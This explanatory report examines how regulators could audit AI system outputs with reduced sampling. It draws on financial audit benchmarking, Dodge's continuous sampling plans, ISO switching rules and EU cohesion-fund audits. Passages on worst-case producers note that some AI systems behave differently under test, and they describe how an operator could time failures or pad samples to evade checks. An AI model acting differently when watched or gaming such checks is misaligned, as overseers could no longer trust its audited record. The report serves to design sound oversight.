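For reasons like these, auditors have to establish a new baseline from time to time. The PCAOB sets no interval and tells them to consider the strength of the IT controls, the changes made to the program and the consequences of an error. The consultancy Protiviti (2022) gives three years as the usual interval. It recommends a new baseline after any significant configuration change and says controls in high-risk areas such as revenue typically can't be benchmarked.

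### Which of these conditions does an AI system meet?

Some parts of an AI system are ordinary programs, such as a list of blocked words or a rule that sends every refusal of a benefit to a human reviewer. An auditor could test such a program once and benchmark it, provided that the operator controls changes to it. The same approach does not carry over to the AI model itself, whether it writes the outputs or filters them.

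The first difficulty is that a language model's answers can vary between runs. The model commonly chooses each word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same question can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on another. If a model used as a filter misses a certain harmful output one time in ten, it will still pass a single test on that output 90% of the time. Ruling out a 5% miss rate for that one output would again take 59 runs without a miss.

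Those 59 runs would cover only one of countless possible inputs. The invoice program also accepts countless invoices, but its rule divides them into a few kinds, and the auditor can read the rule and test each kind. A language model has no such written rule, and it may treat two questions differently even if they look alike to the auditor, so a good answer to one is weak evidence about the other.

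Random sampling from a complete log deals with both problems, because the log contains failures from difficult inputs and from unlucky runs in the proportions in which they occurred. The auditor of an AI model therefore has to give up the single test and go back to the sample sizes for human work.

The result of a sample is harder to apply to later outputs, because the system may change. An operator can change the model, the prompt (the model's standing instructions), the tools it can use or the data it looks up. In an ordinary application, the auditor can often see that a change to the payroll module does not affect the invoice check. A model has no separate invoice module, so a new version may behave differently on any task, including those its developer did not mean to change.

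The operator may not even know about a change. Many operators use a model over the internet, and the company that developed it can replace it on its own computers. The PCAOB reasons that customers who can't alter purchased software have good grounds to think it is unchanged. That holds for a program installed on the customer's own machines, but not for a model that the provider can change without the customer's involvement.

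When an outside supplier processes a company's transactions, the company's auditor can rely on a report by the supplier's own auditor. If a significant time has passed since the tests in that report, the PCAOB requires the company's auditor to ask its managers whether they know of any changes at the supplier. They might have noticed a revised contract or errors in the supplier's work. Asking the operator of an AI system the same question fails if the provider changes the model without telling the operator and the outputs look much the same. A company's auditor can also contact the supplier or test its controls on site, but a regulator would probably need a legal right to do so with an AI provider.

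According to the AUASB, the IAASB's draft of ISA 330 includes guidance on how emerging technologies could affect how consistently automated controls operate.

### What a fixed version and a change log would restore

If the operator agreed to keep the model version, prompt, settings, tools and data source fixed, and to log every change, the system in use would again be the one the auditor tested, which is the main condition for benchmarking. The calibration results would then still describe how the system handles the same mix of inputs. The auditor could also use the log to see when the old evidence stops applying and a new calibration phase has to begin.

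The log needs its own controls, because if the people who change the system can also edit the log, the auditor learns only what they choose to record. An operator that runs a model on its own computers can give the auditor a digital fingerprint of the model file. The fingerprint changes if anyone alters the file, so it would serve the same purpose as the PCAOB's record of compilation dates. An operator that uses a provider's model may have only a version name, and would need the provider's assurance that the same name always refers to the same model.

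The saving also depends on how often the system changes. Suppose a regulator wants a monthly conclusion at a tolerable rate of 1% and 95% confidence, and will accept a control risk of 10% once the calibration phase has gone well. A calibration month then requires a sample of 299 outputs, and a reduced month requires 69.

| Changes that require recalibration | Outputs to check in a year |
|---|---|
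| None after the first month | 1,058 |
| One each quarter | 1,748 |
| One each month | 3,588 |

An operator that changes its model every month would never reach the reduced phase. Exempting minor changes would help, but someone would have to show that they were minor. Measured differences between versions of the same model are a reason not to rely on the developer's word for this.

Even when the version is fixed, a system can give different answers to the same input. The operator could turn off the random choice of words, but small differences in how computers carry out the calculations can still change an answer. Even if the answers were perfectly repeatable, one test would not be enough, because it would show only how the system handles that exact input.

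A system's inputs and surroundings can also change while the system stays the same. The public may start to ask about a new benefit, or reviewers may grow less careful as they get used to good outputs. The FRC's list of factors that auditors must consider under ISA 330 includes whether the *lack* of a change in a control creates a risk when circumstances change. For instance, if doctors stop recommending a drug in June, a medical system that still runs on its January model and data may keep recommending it, and the system's change log would be empty.

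## When can an inspector stop checking every item?

Auditing standards largely leave auditors to judge when old evidence has become too weak to rely on. Since the 1940s, factory inspectors have had fixed rules for a similar decision, which set how many good items justify lighter checking and which results end it. Statisticians have also calculated how many faulty items get through, even when a producer exploits the rules as fully as possible.

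### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Harold Dodge, one of the founders of statistical quality control, published the first plan for a continuous production line in 1943. Statisticians call it CSP-1. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets it out in two steps:

1. Check every item until *i* items in a row are good.
2. Then check only a random fraction *f* of the items. At the first defect, go back to step 1.

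Suppose a factory makes door locks and its inspector uses *i* = 100 and *f* = 1/20. The inspector tests every lock until 100 in a row work, and then tests about one in 20. If a sampled lock jams, the inspector goes back to testing every lock until another 100 in a row work. The inspector replaces each defective lock with a good one before delivery. Mikami points out in *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* that the plan suits only tests that leave the item usable.

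Defective lots often come in bunches, according to Stephens and Dodge (1966), in *Two-Stage Chain Sampling Inspection Plans with Different Sample Sizes*. A single defect is therefore a reason to look more closely at what follows, and can justify going back to full checking. If every lock had the same independent chance of being defective, an inspector would learn nothing about the next lock from finding one that jammed.

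The run of 100 good locks is weaker evidence than 100 good locks in a fixed sample. With a fixed sample, the inspector could use the zero-failure formula to rule out a defect rate above about 3% at 95% confidence. Under Dodge's plan, the inspector keeps testing until 100 good locks in a row turn up, which eventually happens on any line that makes some good locks. If 5% of locks are defective, this takes 3,358 locks on average, and the inspector then moves to sampling even though the line is no better than before. A regulator who let an operator repeat the calibration phase until it passed would have the same problem.

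### How many defects get through

Let *p* be the share of defective items and *q* = 1 − *p* the share of good ones. Dodge assumed that *p* stays constant and that items are independent.

Each attempt at a run of *i* good items succeeds with probability *q*ⁱ. On average, (1 − *q*ⁱ) / *q*ⁱ attempts fail before one succeeds, and each failed attempt ends with a defect. Since defects make up a share *p* of the items, the average length of full checking is that number divided by *p*:

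*u* = (1 − *q*ⁱ) / (*p* *q*ⁱ)

During sampling, each item has a chance *f* × *p* of being both checked and defective, so sampling lasts *v* = 1 / (*f* *p*) items on average. The inspector checks all *u* items in the first step and *f* *v* of the *v* items in the second. The average fraction inspected is therefore

*F* = (*u* + *f* *v*) / (*u* + *v*) = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*) *q*ⁱ)

Defects get through only among the unchecked items. If the inspector replaces every defect they find, the share of delivered items that are defective is *p* (1 − *F*). In the lock example this gives:

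| Defective locks made | Locks checked | Defective locks delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.5% | 0.09% |
| 0.5% | 8.0% | 0.46% |
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.87% |
| 2.5% | 39.8% | 1.50% |
| 5% | 89.9% | 0.51% |
| 10% | 99.95% | 0.005% |

The share of defective locks delivered peaks at about 1.5%, when about 2.5% of the locks made are defective. Above that 2.5%, the inspector checks every lock so much of the time that deliveries improve as production gets worse. Quality engineers call the peak the average outgoing quality limit. The inspector ends up checking few of a good producer's locks and nearly all of a bad one's, without needing to know in advance which kind of producer it is.

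The limit assumes that the inspector recognises every defect in the locks they check. If they miss one in five defective locks, a line that makes 20% defective locks delivers about 4% defective even when they check every lock.

The limit is also a long-run average, so some stretches can be much worse. During sampling, each defect has only a one in 20 chance of being checked, so on average 19 get through before the inspector catches one. The defect rate affects only how long this takes. If every lock became defective, the inspector would find out after about 20 locks on average. With 10% defective it would take 200 locks, and with 1%, 2,000.

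Dodge suggested choosing *f* with such delays in mind. With *f* = 1/20, 598 locks must pass before the inspector has a 95% chance of catching a jump to 10% defective. Hryniewicz also gives a formula by Hillier (1964) for the number of defects delivered beyond what the long-run limit would allow when quality suddenly falls. In the lock example, the average number of these extra defects is at most about 17.5.

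Frequent returns to full checking are hard to organise, so Dodge and Torrey proposed a more lenient version, CSP-2, in 1951. The inspector returns to full checking only if a second defect turns up soon after the first, usually within the next *i* checked items. With 0.1% of locks defective, the inspector would return to full checking about once every 230,000 sampled locks instead of once every 20,000. The long-run limit rises from 1.5% to 1.9%. The inspector also responds more slowly to a sudden fall in quality under CSP-2, so Dodge and Torrey proposed CSP-3 as well. Under CSP-3, the inspector checks the next four items after any defect and returns to full checking at once if one of them is defective.

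### When quality depends on the checking

The 1.5% limit holds only if quality stays constant. *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (Lieberman, 1953) proves that the plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, although a different one. *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman, 1959) derives the limit for an inspector who checks each item with a fixed probability, and studies modified versions of the plan.

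The worst case follows from the 19 missed defects. In each cycle of full checking and sampling, on average 1/*f* − 1 defects get through before the inspector catches one. A producer who wants to deliver as many defects as possible can't raise that number, but can shorten the cycle. Full checking is shortest when every item is good, and then takes *i* items. Sampling is shortest when every item is bad, and then takes 1/*f* items on average. The largest possible share of defects among delivered items is therefore

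(1/*f* − 1) / (1/*f* + *i*)

In the lock example this is 19 / 120, or 15.8%, more than ten times the limit for constant quality. (If the inspector removes defective locks without replacing them, it is 19 / 119, or 16.0%.)

Plans with the same limit for constant quality can have very different worst cases:

| Good items in a row needed | Fraction checked afterwards | Limit if quality is constant | Worst case |
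|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.4% | 1.5% | 8.0% |
| 100 | 5% | 1.5% | 15.8% |
| 200 | 0.58% | 1.5% | 46% |

If quality is constant, doubling the clean run from 100 to 200 items justifies much lighter checking afterwards. But it does not protect against a producer whose quality is good only during the run. A regulator who doubts that an operator will behave the same way after the run should therefore spend more of the checking budget on the reduced-sampling phase.

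The worst-case formula also depends on how the inspector picks items. Hryniewicz gives the same formula for two methods, one that checks each item with probability *f* and one that draws a random item from each block of 1/*f* items. The survey credits the result for the first method to Lieberman and the result for the second to Derman and colleagues. It may have swapped the two, since the abstract by Derman and colleagues describes the first method.

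Drawing from blocks works only if the producer can't see which item the inspector took. Otherwise, the producer could send good locks until the inspector has taken one from the block of 20, then send defective locks for the rest of the block. On average, 47.5% of the locks would be defective, and the inspector would never find one. If the inspector took every twentieth lock, a producer who knew this could make the other 19 defective. If the inspector makes an independent random draw for each lock, watching the inspector doesn't help the producer. An auditor who draws from a complete log after the outputs exist also avoids the problem, if the operator can't alter the log.

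Checking the rest of the block after finding a defect helps too. In CSP-5, a version of this that Derman and colleagues studied, the inspector does so and then returns to full checking. By the formula that Hryniewicz reports, this lowers the worst case in the lock example from 15.8% to 8.4%, but it requires 19 extra checks per defect found. The producer then does the most damage by putting about six defective locks in each block of 20. An auditor could similarly read the outputs logged around each failure.

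*Markovian Decision Models for the Evaluation of a Large Class* (White, 1965) treats the worst case as a decision problem in which Nature chooses when to submit defects. Critics often object that real producers hardly behave this way, and Hryniewicz likens White's Nature to an omniscient "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector. The objection is fair for a worn machine tool, which breaks down regardless of the inspector's schedule. It is less convincing when workers can see that the inspector is testing every lock and have a reason to cut costs later. An AI operator may have the same knowledge and reason, and some AI systems behave differently under test.

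Even so, 15.8% is an upper limit and a poor forecast, because the producer can reach it only by switching between perfect and useless locks at exactly the right moments. A producer who cuts corners only slightly during sampling would deliver far fewer defects, but could continue for longer before the inspector noticed.

### ISO's switching rules

Many producers deliver in lots, which are batches of items made under essentially the same conditions. An inspector can check a sample from each lot and accept or reject the whole lot based on the result. ISO 2859-1, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, contains sampling plans for this and rules for switching between stricter and lighter plans. It applies to records and administrative procedures as well as goods.

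ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) replaced the 1999 edition. ISO dates its publication to January 2026, but Vandenbemden, a member of a US standards committee, reported in an April column, *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (2026), that editors had introduced errors that still needed correcting before publication.

ISO's sampling plans are built around an acceptance quality limit, which ISO defines as the worst tolerable quality level. A population at an auditor's tolerable rate will probably fail the auditor's test, but a lot as bad as the acceptance quality limit may have a fairly high chance of acceptance, according to a note in the final draft of the new edition of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025). The plan for normal inspection protects producers that do better than the limit from having their lots rejected, and the switching rules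 put pressure on those that do worse. A regulator who treated the limit as a tolerable rate would get much less assurance than expected.

Inspection starts at the normal level. The chart in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives these triggers for leaving each level:

| Change | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | 2 rejected lots among 5 or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | 5 accepted lots in a row |
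| Tightened to discontinued | 5 rejected lots during tightened inspection |
| Normal to reduced | A switching score of at least 30 |
| Reduced to normal | 1 rejected lot |

Tightened inspection makes it harder for a lot to pass. Under reduced inspection, the inspector usually takes a smaller sample. The switching score is a running record of good results under normal inspection. The chart probably follows the 1999 edition, because it has no skip-lot level. ISO published a new edition in January, but its foreword doesn't list any change to the switching triggers among the main changes.

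The rules make reduced inspection easier to lose than to earn. A producer needs a series of good lots to reach it, and a single rejected lot ends it. ISO also describes the move to stricter inspection as automatic protection for the consumer, and the move to reduced inspection as an incentive that the authority in charge may offer. Auditors have more freedom after finding one deviation, because some accounting firms let them test a larger sample.

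Tightened inspection begins after two rejections within five lots, which rarely happens through bad luck alone. If each lot has a 5% chance of rejection, a given set of five lots contains two or more rejections only 2.3% of the time. This rises to 47% if each lot has a 30% chance of rejection, so the inspector is likely to switch before long.

Under ISO's rules for discontinuation, a producer whose lots keep failing tightened inspection can no longer have them accepted on the basis of samples until it improves its process. Dodge's plan has no such rule, so a bad producer can stay in full checking forever. If an AI system kept failing, a regulator could similarly suspend sampled audits and require the operator to fix the system before they resume. Whether the system could stay in use meanwhile would depend on the regulator's legal powers.

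### Skipping whole lots

The 2026 edition adds a lighter level, skip-lot inspection, in which the inspector leaves some lots unchecked. A producer can reach it from normal or reduced inspection. According to the final draft, it can begin when the results for the ten preceding lots meet the criteria, and the inspector then checks two lots in five, chosen at random. It is meant for high-quality products from a producer with a satisfactory quality assurance system and effective controls, so someone has to assess the controls as well as the samples, as in a financial audit.

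ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2005), an older standard devoted to this method, describes how a supplier qualifies. It allows inspection of anywhere from one lot in two to one in five, though these and other details may differ in the new edition.

The supplier must have:

- a documented system for controlling product quality and design changes, which ISO assumes includes the supplier's own inspection of every lot
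- a way to detect and correct shifts in quality, and to monitor process changes that could cause them
- no recent change that might harm quality.

The product has to qualify separately. Its design must be stable, and none of its possible defects may be classed as critical. It must have been in essentially continuous production for six months, or for another period the parties agree on, with no tightened inspection while it was qualifying. At least ten lots in a row must pass on first submission, and the product must score 50 points within 20 lots.

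The points each lot earns depend on the sampling plan. Under normal inspection with a plan that allows one defect per sample, a lot earns 5 points if its sample is clean and 1 if the sample has one defect, so ten lots with clean samples are enough. With a plan that allows no defects, each accepted lot earns 3 points, so 17 are needed. Under reduced inspection, the inspector awards fewer points because each lot provides less information. A rejected lot resets the score to zero under any of these plans.

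The same score helps decide whether the supplier stays on skip-lot inspection. The 2005 standard distinguishes disqualification from an interruption, during which the inspector samples every lot again and the supplier may requalify. The authority in charge also rechecks the supplier and the product at agreed intervals to see whether the supplier still follows its own quality procedures. In the final draft of the new edition, an interruption ends with a return to continuous inspection, and the switching rules include a route from skip-lot back to normal inspection.

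Skipping lots delays the discovery of a problem, as Dodge's sampling does. If each lot independently has a two in five chance of being checked, and the inspector rejects every bad lot they check, an average of 1.5 bad lots get through before the first rejection. The chance that five or more get through is about 8%. At one lot in five, the lightest frequency in the older standard, the average rises to four bad lots, each of which could contain thousands of items.

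The 2005 standard requires "reason to believe" that the unchecked lots are of the same quality as the checked ones. Random selection supports this belief as long as the supplier doesn't learn which lots the inspector will check until after making them. The supplier also has to keep its process unchanged, which is why so many of the conditions concern stability.

Many AI systems would fail these conditions. If a regulator treated each day's outputs as a lot, an operator could collect ten good lots in less than two weeks. But an operator that changes its model every month could hardly show six months of production with a stable design. The ban on critical defects would probably exclude a medical system that could recommend a fatal dose, however good its record. A regulator could reasonably copy these exclusions, since they rule out the lightest checking for systems where an unnoticed change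 or a single failure would do the most harm.

### Checking before or after delivery

Under Dodge's plan, the inspector measures quality and also removes the defects they find before delivery. The 1.5% and 15.8% limits both depend on this removal, which isn't possible in an audit done after delivery.

Suppose an AI system writes letters about welfare benefits and 5% of them contain an error. If human reviewers apply Dodge's plan before the letters go out, with the same settings as for the locks, they check about 90% of the letters, and about 0.5% of those sent are wrong. An auditor who applies the same rule to last month's log also checks about 90%, but 5% of the letters sent were wrong. If the system got 30% of its letters wrong, the auditor would very probably keep checking every letter, and 30% of the letters people received would still be wrong. The auditor can have the operator correct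 any errors found in the audit, but some people may already have missed a payment or a deadline for appeal.

A regulator could therefore adopt Dodge's rule for when to switch between heavy and light checking, but couldn't promise the public that defects would stay within his limit. For that, the operator would have to run the plan, and its reviewers would have to hold back each output during full checking until they had checked it. Dodge's plan would then be one of the operator's controls, and an auditor could test whether reviewers went back to full checking each time they found a failure. Holding outputs back is practical for benefit letters, which can wait a day, but much less so for a chatbot whose users expect an answer in seconds.

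## What happened where the law allows smaller samples for reliable systems?

Financial auditors and factory inspectors both check fewer items after good results, and EU law lets national auditors do the same for cohesion policy, one of the EU's largest areas of spending. Cohesion policy funds projects such as transport links and job schemes for young people to narrow the gaps between richer and poorer regions, and had a budget of €409 billion for 2014 to 2020. National auditors check a sample of the spending, and the sample can be smaller if they have rated the controls as reliable. The European Court of Auditors (ECA) has re-checked more than a thousand of the items they checked and found many errors that they had missed.

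### How a rating becomes a sample size

Every cohesion programme has a managing authority, a national or regional body that selects projects and reimburses their costs. Under the 2014–2020 rules, it had to verify each claim for reimbursement, and this was the main control. A separate audit authority tests how well the system works and checks a random sample of the spending. The European Commission, which is responsible for the EU budget as a whole, builds on the audit authority's results instead of repeating its work. EU officials call this approach "single audit".

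Article 28 of Delegated Regulation 480/2014, *Methodology for the selection of the sample of operations*, requires the audit authority to rate the system's reliability as high, average or low. The sample of operations must then provide at least 60% confidence if reliability is high, and at least 90% if it is low. The tolerable error rate cannot exceed 2% of the spending.

At a tolerable rate of 2%, the zero-failure formula gives a sample of 46 items for 60% confidence (ln 0.40 / ln 0.98) and 114 items for 90% confidence (ln 0.10 / ln 0.98). A high rating therefore cuts the sample by 68 items, or 60%. Real samples differ because audit authorities usually expect some errors, measure them in euros, and often give larger payments a higher chance of selection.

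On its own, a sample with 60% confidence would pass a population with an error rate at the 2% limit four times out of ten. The regulation requires the combined assurance from the system tests and the direct sample to be high. If "high" means an audit risk of 5%, then under the audit risk model the 60% sample is enough only where control risk is at most 0.05 / 0.40, or 12.5%, so the controls would have to stop at least seven of every eight material errors.

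For 2021–2027, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023) goes further by letting audit authorities cap the sample at 50 units for systems in the best two categories. The cap covers the whole population, even when that population includes several programmes from more than one funding period. Programmes under "enhanced proportionate arrangements" need only 30 units. Under the parent regulation, 2021/1060, programmes qualify for these arrangements if, for two years in a row, the Commission has found their systems effective and their error rates have been within the 2% limit. This resembles a calibration phase followed by a phase of reduced sampling.

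| Rule | Items | Confidence at a 2% tolerable rate if all are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Low reliability | 114 | 90% |
| High reliability | 46 | 60% |
| Cap for the best two categories | 50 | 64% |
| Enhanced proportionate arrangements | 30 | 45% |

The Commission justifies the cap of 50 because it simplifies procedures and lowers costs, not because it gives a particular level of confidence. An authority that expects several errors might need far more than 50 items under the usual formulas, but it can still stop at 50. The sample of 30 items matches the smallest in the ECA's table, which auditors can use only when controls are excellent and inherent risk is lower.

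A separate rule allows the audit authority to take a non-statistical sample of at least 10% of the items when there are fewer than 300. If four of 200 items are faulty, a random sample of 20 would miss all four about 65% of the time.

The EU also made the controls lighter for 2021–2027. Managing authorities no longer have to verify every claim and can concentrate on the riskiest ones. The Commission expects this to help, but the ECA is concerned that some claims may now receive no verification. A rating earned when a managing authority verified everything is weak evidence about a system that verifies only part of the spending.

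### What the Court of Auditors found

The European Court of Auditors' *An overview of the assurance framework and the key factors* (2024) covers re-checks of 2014–2020 spending. Between 2017 and 2022, the Court's auditors examined a representative sample of 1,157 transactions from 87 assurance packages, the sets of accounts, declarations and audit opinions that countries send to the Commission each year. Audit authorities had already checked 1,077 of the transactions. Another 71 concerned financial instruments such as loans, and the remaining nine came from outside the audit authorities' samples.

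The ECA found 171 errors with a measurable financial effect, equal to 15% of the sample. It estimated that errors affected 4.8% of the spending, down from 6.0% at a similar stage of the 2007–2013 period. These errors remained after the national authorities had finished their own checks and corrections.

In 51 of the 87 packages, the ECA's auditors found errors that the audit authority had missed. In 43, the additional errors pushed the error rate above 2%. By the ECA's count, the audit authorities themselves had reported a rate that high only 33 times in the whole period, in 25 of more than 400 programmes.

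The Commission's own audits gave similar results. In 162 audits between 2017 and 2022, its staff reviewed the audit authorities' work and repeated some of their checks. In 118 of these (73%), they concluded that the audit authority had reported too low an error rate, and in 67 (41%) they recalculated the rate at over 2%. The Commission chooses the programmes it considers riskiest, a bias the ECA's sample doesn't have, so 73% is probably too high for audit authorities in general.

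Even the ECA's figure of 43 packages may be too low. It audited some packages in several years, and counting each year separately gives 138 packages, with about eight transactions each. If 15% of the transactions in a package contained an undetected error, a random sample of eight would contain no errors 27% of the time.

More recent error rates cover a wider part of the budget that also includes programmes such as the Erasmus+ student exchanges. The rate was 9.3% for 2023 and 5.7% for 2024, according to the European Court of Auditors' summary of its 2024 annual report. Audit authorities had reported a rate of 2% or less in all but one of the 30 packages in the 2024 sample, but the Court concluded that the true rate was above 2% in 16 of them.

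The rate rose to 6.6% for 2025, The Brussels Times reported in October 2026. This may not mean that spending got worse, because the margin of error is wide (the ECA's range for 2024 was 3.3% to 8.1%). Across all EU spending in 2025, ineligible projects or costs made up 51% of the estimated error, according to Eunews' *MFF 2028–2034* (2026).

### Errors that survived a check

Nearly all the transactions that the ECA examined were ones that an audit authority had already selected and checked. The authority had checked the faulty item and either passed it or corrected it too little. This is non-sampling risk, not a result of checking too few items. If the same staff had checked ten times as many items in the same way, they would have missed errors in the additional items too.

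The ECA found that audit authorities could have prevented 170 of the 171 errors. It found weaknesses in the work of 40 of the 43 audit authorities, and these affected more than half of the transactions it examined. For about 27% of transactions, the checks themselves were poor or incomplete, and for about a third, the files didn't contain enough documentation. Problems with sample selection were less common, occurring at seven of the 43 authorities.

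Many authorities relied too heavily on what the recipients of the money said about themselves. In two French projects for young people who were not in work, education or training, the only evidence of participants' status was their own declarations. The audit authorities did not test even a sample of these declarations. When the ECA's auditors looked for other evidence, they found that a quarter of the participants in their sample had jobs. Rereading the declarations would not have exposed the problem, just as comparing an inflated invoice with a matching false delivery note would not reveal the inflation.

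For 2024, audit authorities had reported 47 errors in the 223 transactions that the ECA examined, and the ECA found 44 more that they had missed or not fully corrected. A year earlier, the numbers were 52 and 49. Audit authorities therefore seem to have dealt properly with only about half of the known errors, although the 44 may include a few from projects that the Commission managed directly.

If an auditor misses half of all faults, a true rate of 2% looks like 1%. A clean sample of 114 items gives 68% confidence instead of 90%, and a clean sample of 46 gives 37% instead of 60%. If the misses were random, the auditor could restore 90% confidence by checking 230 items.

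Audit authorities missed some kinds of error much more often than others. Projects that should never have received funding, and breaches of the EU's rules on government subsidies to companies, made up 3% of the errors that audit authorities reported from 2018 to 2022. They made up about a fifth of the additional errors that the ECA measured, but 42% of its estimated error rate, because such a breach often makes the whole payment irregular. An authority whose checklist has no question about subsidies can miss these breaches in all 230 items.

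The number of errors is also a poor guide to their size. German audit authorities reported many irregularities of low value. The ECA's auditors found few additional errors in Germany, but these were large, and the country was the third-biggest contributor to the overall error rate.

Better checks seem to help. In 2007–2013, breaches of the rules on public contracts accounted for 45% of the ECA's estimated error. In 2013 the Commission started an action plan that included updating audit checklists to focus the authorities on such breaches. In the transactions that the ECA later examined, audit authorities had already found and corrected 80 of these errors, and the ECA found 33 more. Public contracts' share of the estimated error fell to 9%. Other things changed over the same years, so the action plan may not explain all of the improvement, but the improvement did not depend on larger samples.

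### Did the smaller samples do any harm?

The 2024 review can't be used to determine what happened where the law allows smaller samples for reliable systems. The ECA did not compare programmes sampled at 60% confidence with those sampled at 90%. It also examined only nine transactions from outside the audit authorities' samples, so it has almost no evidence about the spending those authorities left unchecked. The fall in the error rate from 6.0% to 4.8% doesn't show the effect of smaller samples either, because the range of 60 to 90% confidence was already established practice in 2007–2013. A proper test would re-check random items from both the audited and the unaudited spending in programmes with high and low ratings.

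Smaller samples could plausibly help. An audit authority with a fixed number of staff could spend about two and a half times as long on each of 46 items as on each of 114. If it used the time to look for evidence beyond the recipients' own declarations, it might find more errors in total. It is unclear whether any authority did this.

The ratings are a better reason for concern, because the audit authority takes a smaller sample on the basis of its own rating of the system. An authority that accepts declarations without evidence when it checks projects may also see no problem when the managing authority does the same. It would then rate weak controls as reliable, take a smaller sample and find few errors, which would seem to confirm the rating. The ECA concluded that managing authorities' checks were not effective enough given the high inherent risk, so at least some of the good ratings were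 probably wrong.

A regulator of AI systems could reduce this danger by having someone else re-check a small random share of the outputs that the auditor has passed. In the EU, the ECA exposed the problem by re-checking audited items.

### Reporting against a 2% limit

An audit authority can give a programme a clean opinion on the legality of its spending only if the error rate after corrections is within the 2% limit. When it reports a higher rate, the national authorities withdraw spending from the accounts, usually just enough to bring the rate down to 2%. Among the packages whose rate the ECA or the Commission later recalculated at above 2%, about 17% had originally been reported at exactly 2%, so a single additional error was enough to put them over the limit.

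The choice of population can also lower the error rate. Under the 2014–2020 rules, audit authorities could include advance payments to financial instruments, which are large and carry little risk. If such advances make up 30% of the accounts and contain no errors, an error rate of 2.8% in the rest of the spending becomes just under 2% overall. An AI operator could get the same effect by including many easy, harmless outputs in the audit, so a regulator would need to sample the difficult ones separately.

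Mistakes in these reports took a long time to have consequences. The Commission can't conclude whether the reported rates are reliable until almost two years after the accounting year ends. It first decided to impose a financial correction for the 2014–2020 period only in September 2025, according to an ECA press release on Presseportal. A regulator overseeing AI used for benefit payments or medical advice could hardly wait that long before returning to heavier checking.

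### The Commission's objections

The Commission disputes the ECA's error rates, partly because the two institutions count different things. According to The Brussels Times' *EU auditors and the European Commission at odds about error rate*, the Commission holds that only irregularities leading to a financial correction should count. Under the 2014–2020 rules, this requires a breach by an economic operator, such as a company or public body that received the money. The ECA counts any payment whose conditions were not fully met, and believes the EU treaties require this.

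This difference explains only part of the gap. The Commission contested some of the errors in three of the six years. The ECA reports that even without those errors, its estimates for those years stay above both 2% and the Commission's figures. Excluding them would have affected only three of the 13 packages with contested errors that the ECA had placed above 2%.

The Commission and the ECA also disagree about timing. The Commission argues that countries continue to correct errors for years after a payment, and it expected an error rate of 1.3% for 2014–2020 once the programmes had closed. The ECA's audit team told The Brussels Times that this figure depends on several estimates and on corrections that had not yet happened, and that there were good reasons to check it after closure. Both figures can be right, because the ECA's describes the accounts when the Commission accepted them and the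 Commission's describes them after closure. The earlier date is better for testing whether audit authorities find errors.

The Commission also objects to the size of the ECA's sample. *European Commission and EU auditors talk past each other about annual audit* (The Brussels Times, October 2025) reports that the Commission contrasted the ECA's sample of about 800 transactions across the whole budget with its own "hundreds of thousands of controls". ECA president Tony Murphy replied that the two institutions were not looking at the same thing and that the Commission was "overcooking" the disagreement. The objection is statistically weak, because a random sample of a few hundred items is enough to show that an error rate is well above 2%, and the lower end of the ECA's range for cohesion in 2024 was 3.3%. The Commission's larger number of controls doesn't settle the question if those controls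 tend to miss the same kinds of error.

Cost is a stronger argument for the Commission. Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors believes that level of error in cohesion policy* reported that in 2021 the Commission called its methods "appropriate" to its objectives, resources and the number of files. Brian Gray, a former head of the Commission's internal audit service, told The Brussels Times that even well-meaning recipients easily break one of the many conditions attached to a grant. He thinks the Commission should be judged on how far it keeps errors down at a reasonable cost, and that the ECA's reports don't help with that. An error rate of 4.8% doesn't mean that 4.8% of the money was wasted, and more thorough checks might cost more than they save.

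The Commission and the ECA agree on more of the basic facts than their dispute suggests. The Commission accepts that errors materially affect cohesion spending, and its own estimate of the error rate in cohesion payments was 2.9% in 2024, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Are EU grants spent legally and regularly in the EU*. The Commission's 162 audits also support the ECA's main finding about the audit authorities.

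### Gold cards for doctors in Texas

Texas went further than the EU and removed the routine check for doctors with a good record. American health insurers often require prior authorisation, which means a doctor must get the insurer's approval before providing a treatment. Under Texas's 2021 gold card law, a doctor whose requests for a particular service are nearly always approved no longer needs approval for it.

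To qualify, doctors need an approval rate of at least 90% for that service and at least five cases of it during the evaluation period. House Bill 3812, an amendment that took effect in September 2025, lengthened that period from six months to a year.

To withdraw an exemption, the insurer has to review a random sample of 5 to 20 of the doctor's claims and find that fewer than 90% met its criteria for medical necessity. With five claims, a single failure is enough. With 20, it takes three. The binomial distribution gives the chance that a doctor loses the exemption:

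| Claims that are truly justified | Chance of withdrawal with 5 claims | Chance of withdrawal with 20 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 23% | 8% |
| 90% | 41% | 32% |
| 80% | 67% | 79% |

With samples this small, good doctors often lose the exemption and bad ones often keep it. Even when 20 claims are sampled, a doctor with one unjustified claim in every five has a 21% chance of keeping it.

The Texas Department of Insurance found that only about 3% of doctors and other providers had earned an exemption under the original rules. Many probably made too few requests for any one service to any one insurer in six months to qualify. The longer period should help, and insurers now also have to count requests made to their affiliates.

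National authorities in the EU avoid corrections if auditors find few errors, whereas a Texas insurer may save money by finding unjustified claims. Texas therefore requires a doctor in the same or a similar specialty to make any decision to withdraw an exemption, and the doctor who loses it can appeal to an independent reviewer.

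## How would a reduced audit of AI outputs work, step by step?

Suppose a benefits agency (the operator) uses an AI system to write 1,000,000 decision letters a year. Each letter tells someone whether they qualify for a benefit, how much they will get and from when. A regulator wants to know how often a letter misstates the person's entitlement. Its auditor has several choices to make before reading any letters.

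### The log and the unit

The population is every letter the agency sent during the period, so the auditor needs a complete log. The auditor can compare the number of entries with the printing company's count, and trace some posted letters back to the log to see whether any are missing from it. The log should contain the final version of each letter, because that is what people act on, and the AI system's draft, so the auditor can see what the agency's reviewers corrected. Cases that the system hands to staff without writing a letter fall outside this population and need a separate audit.

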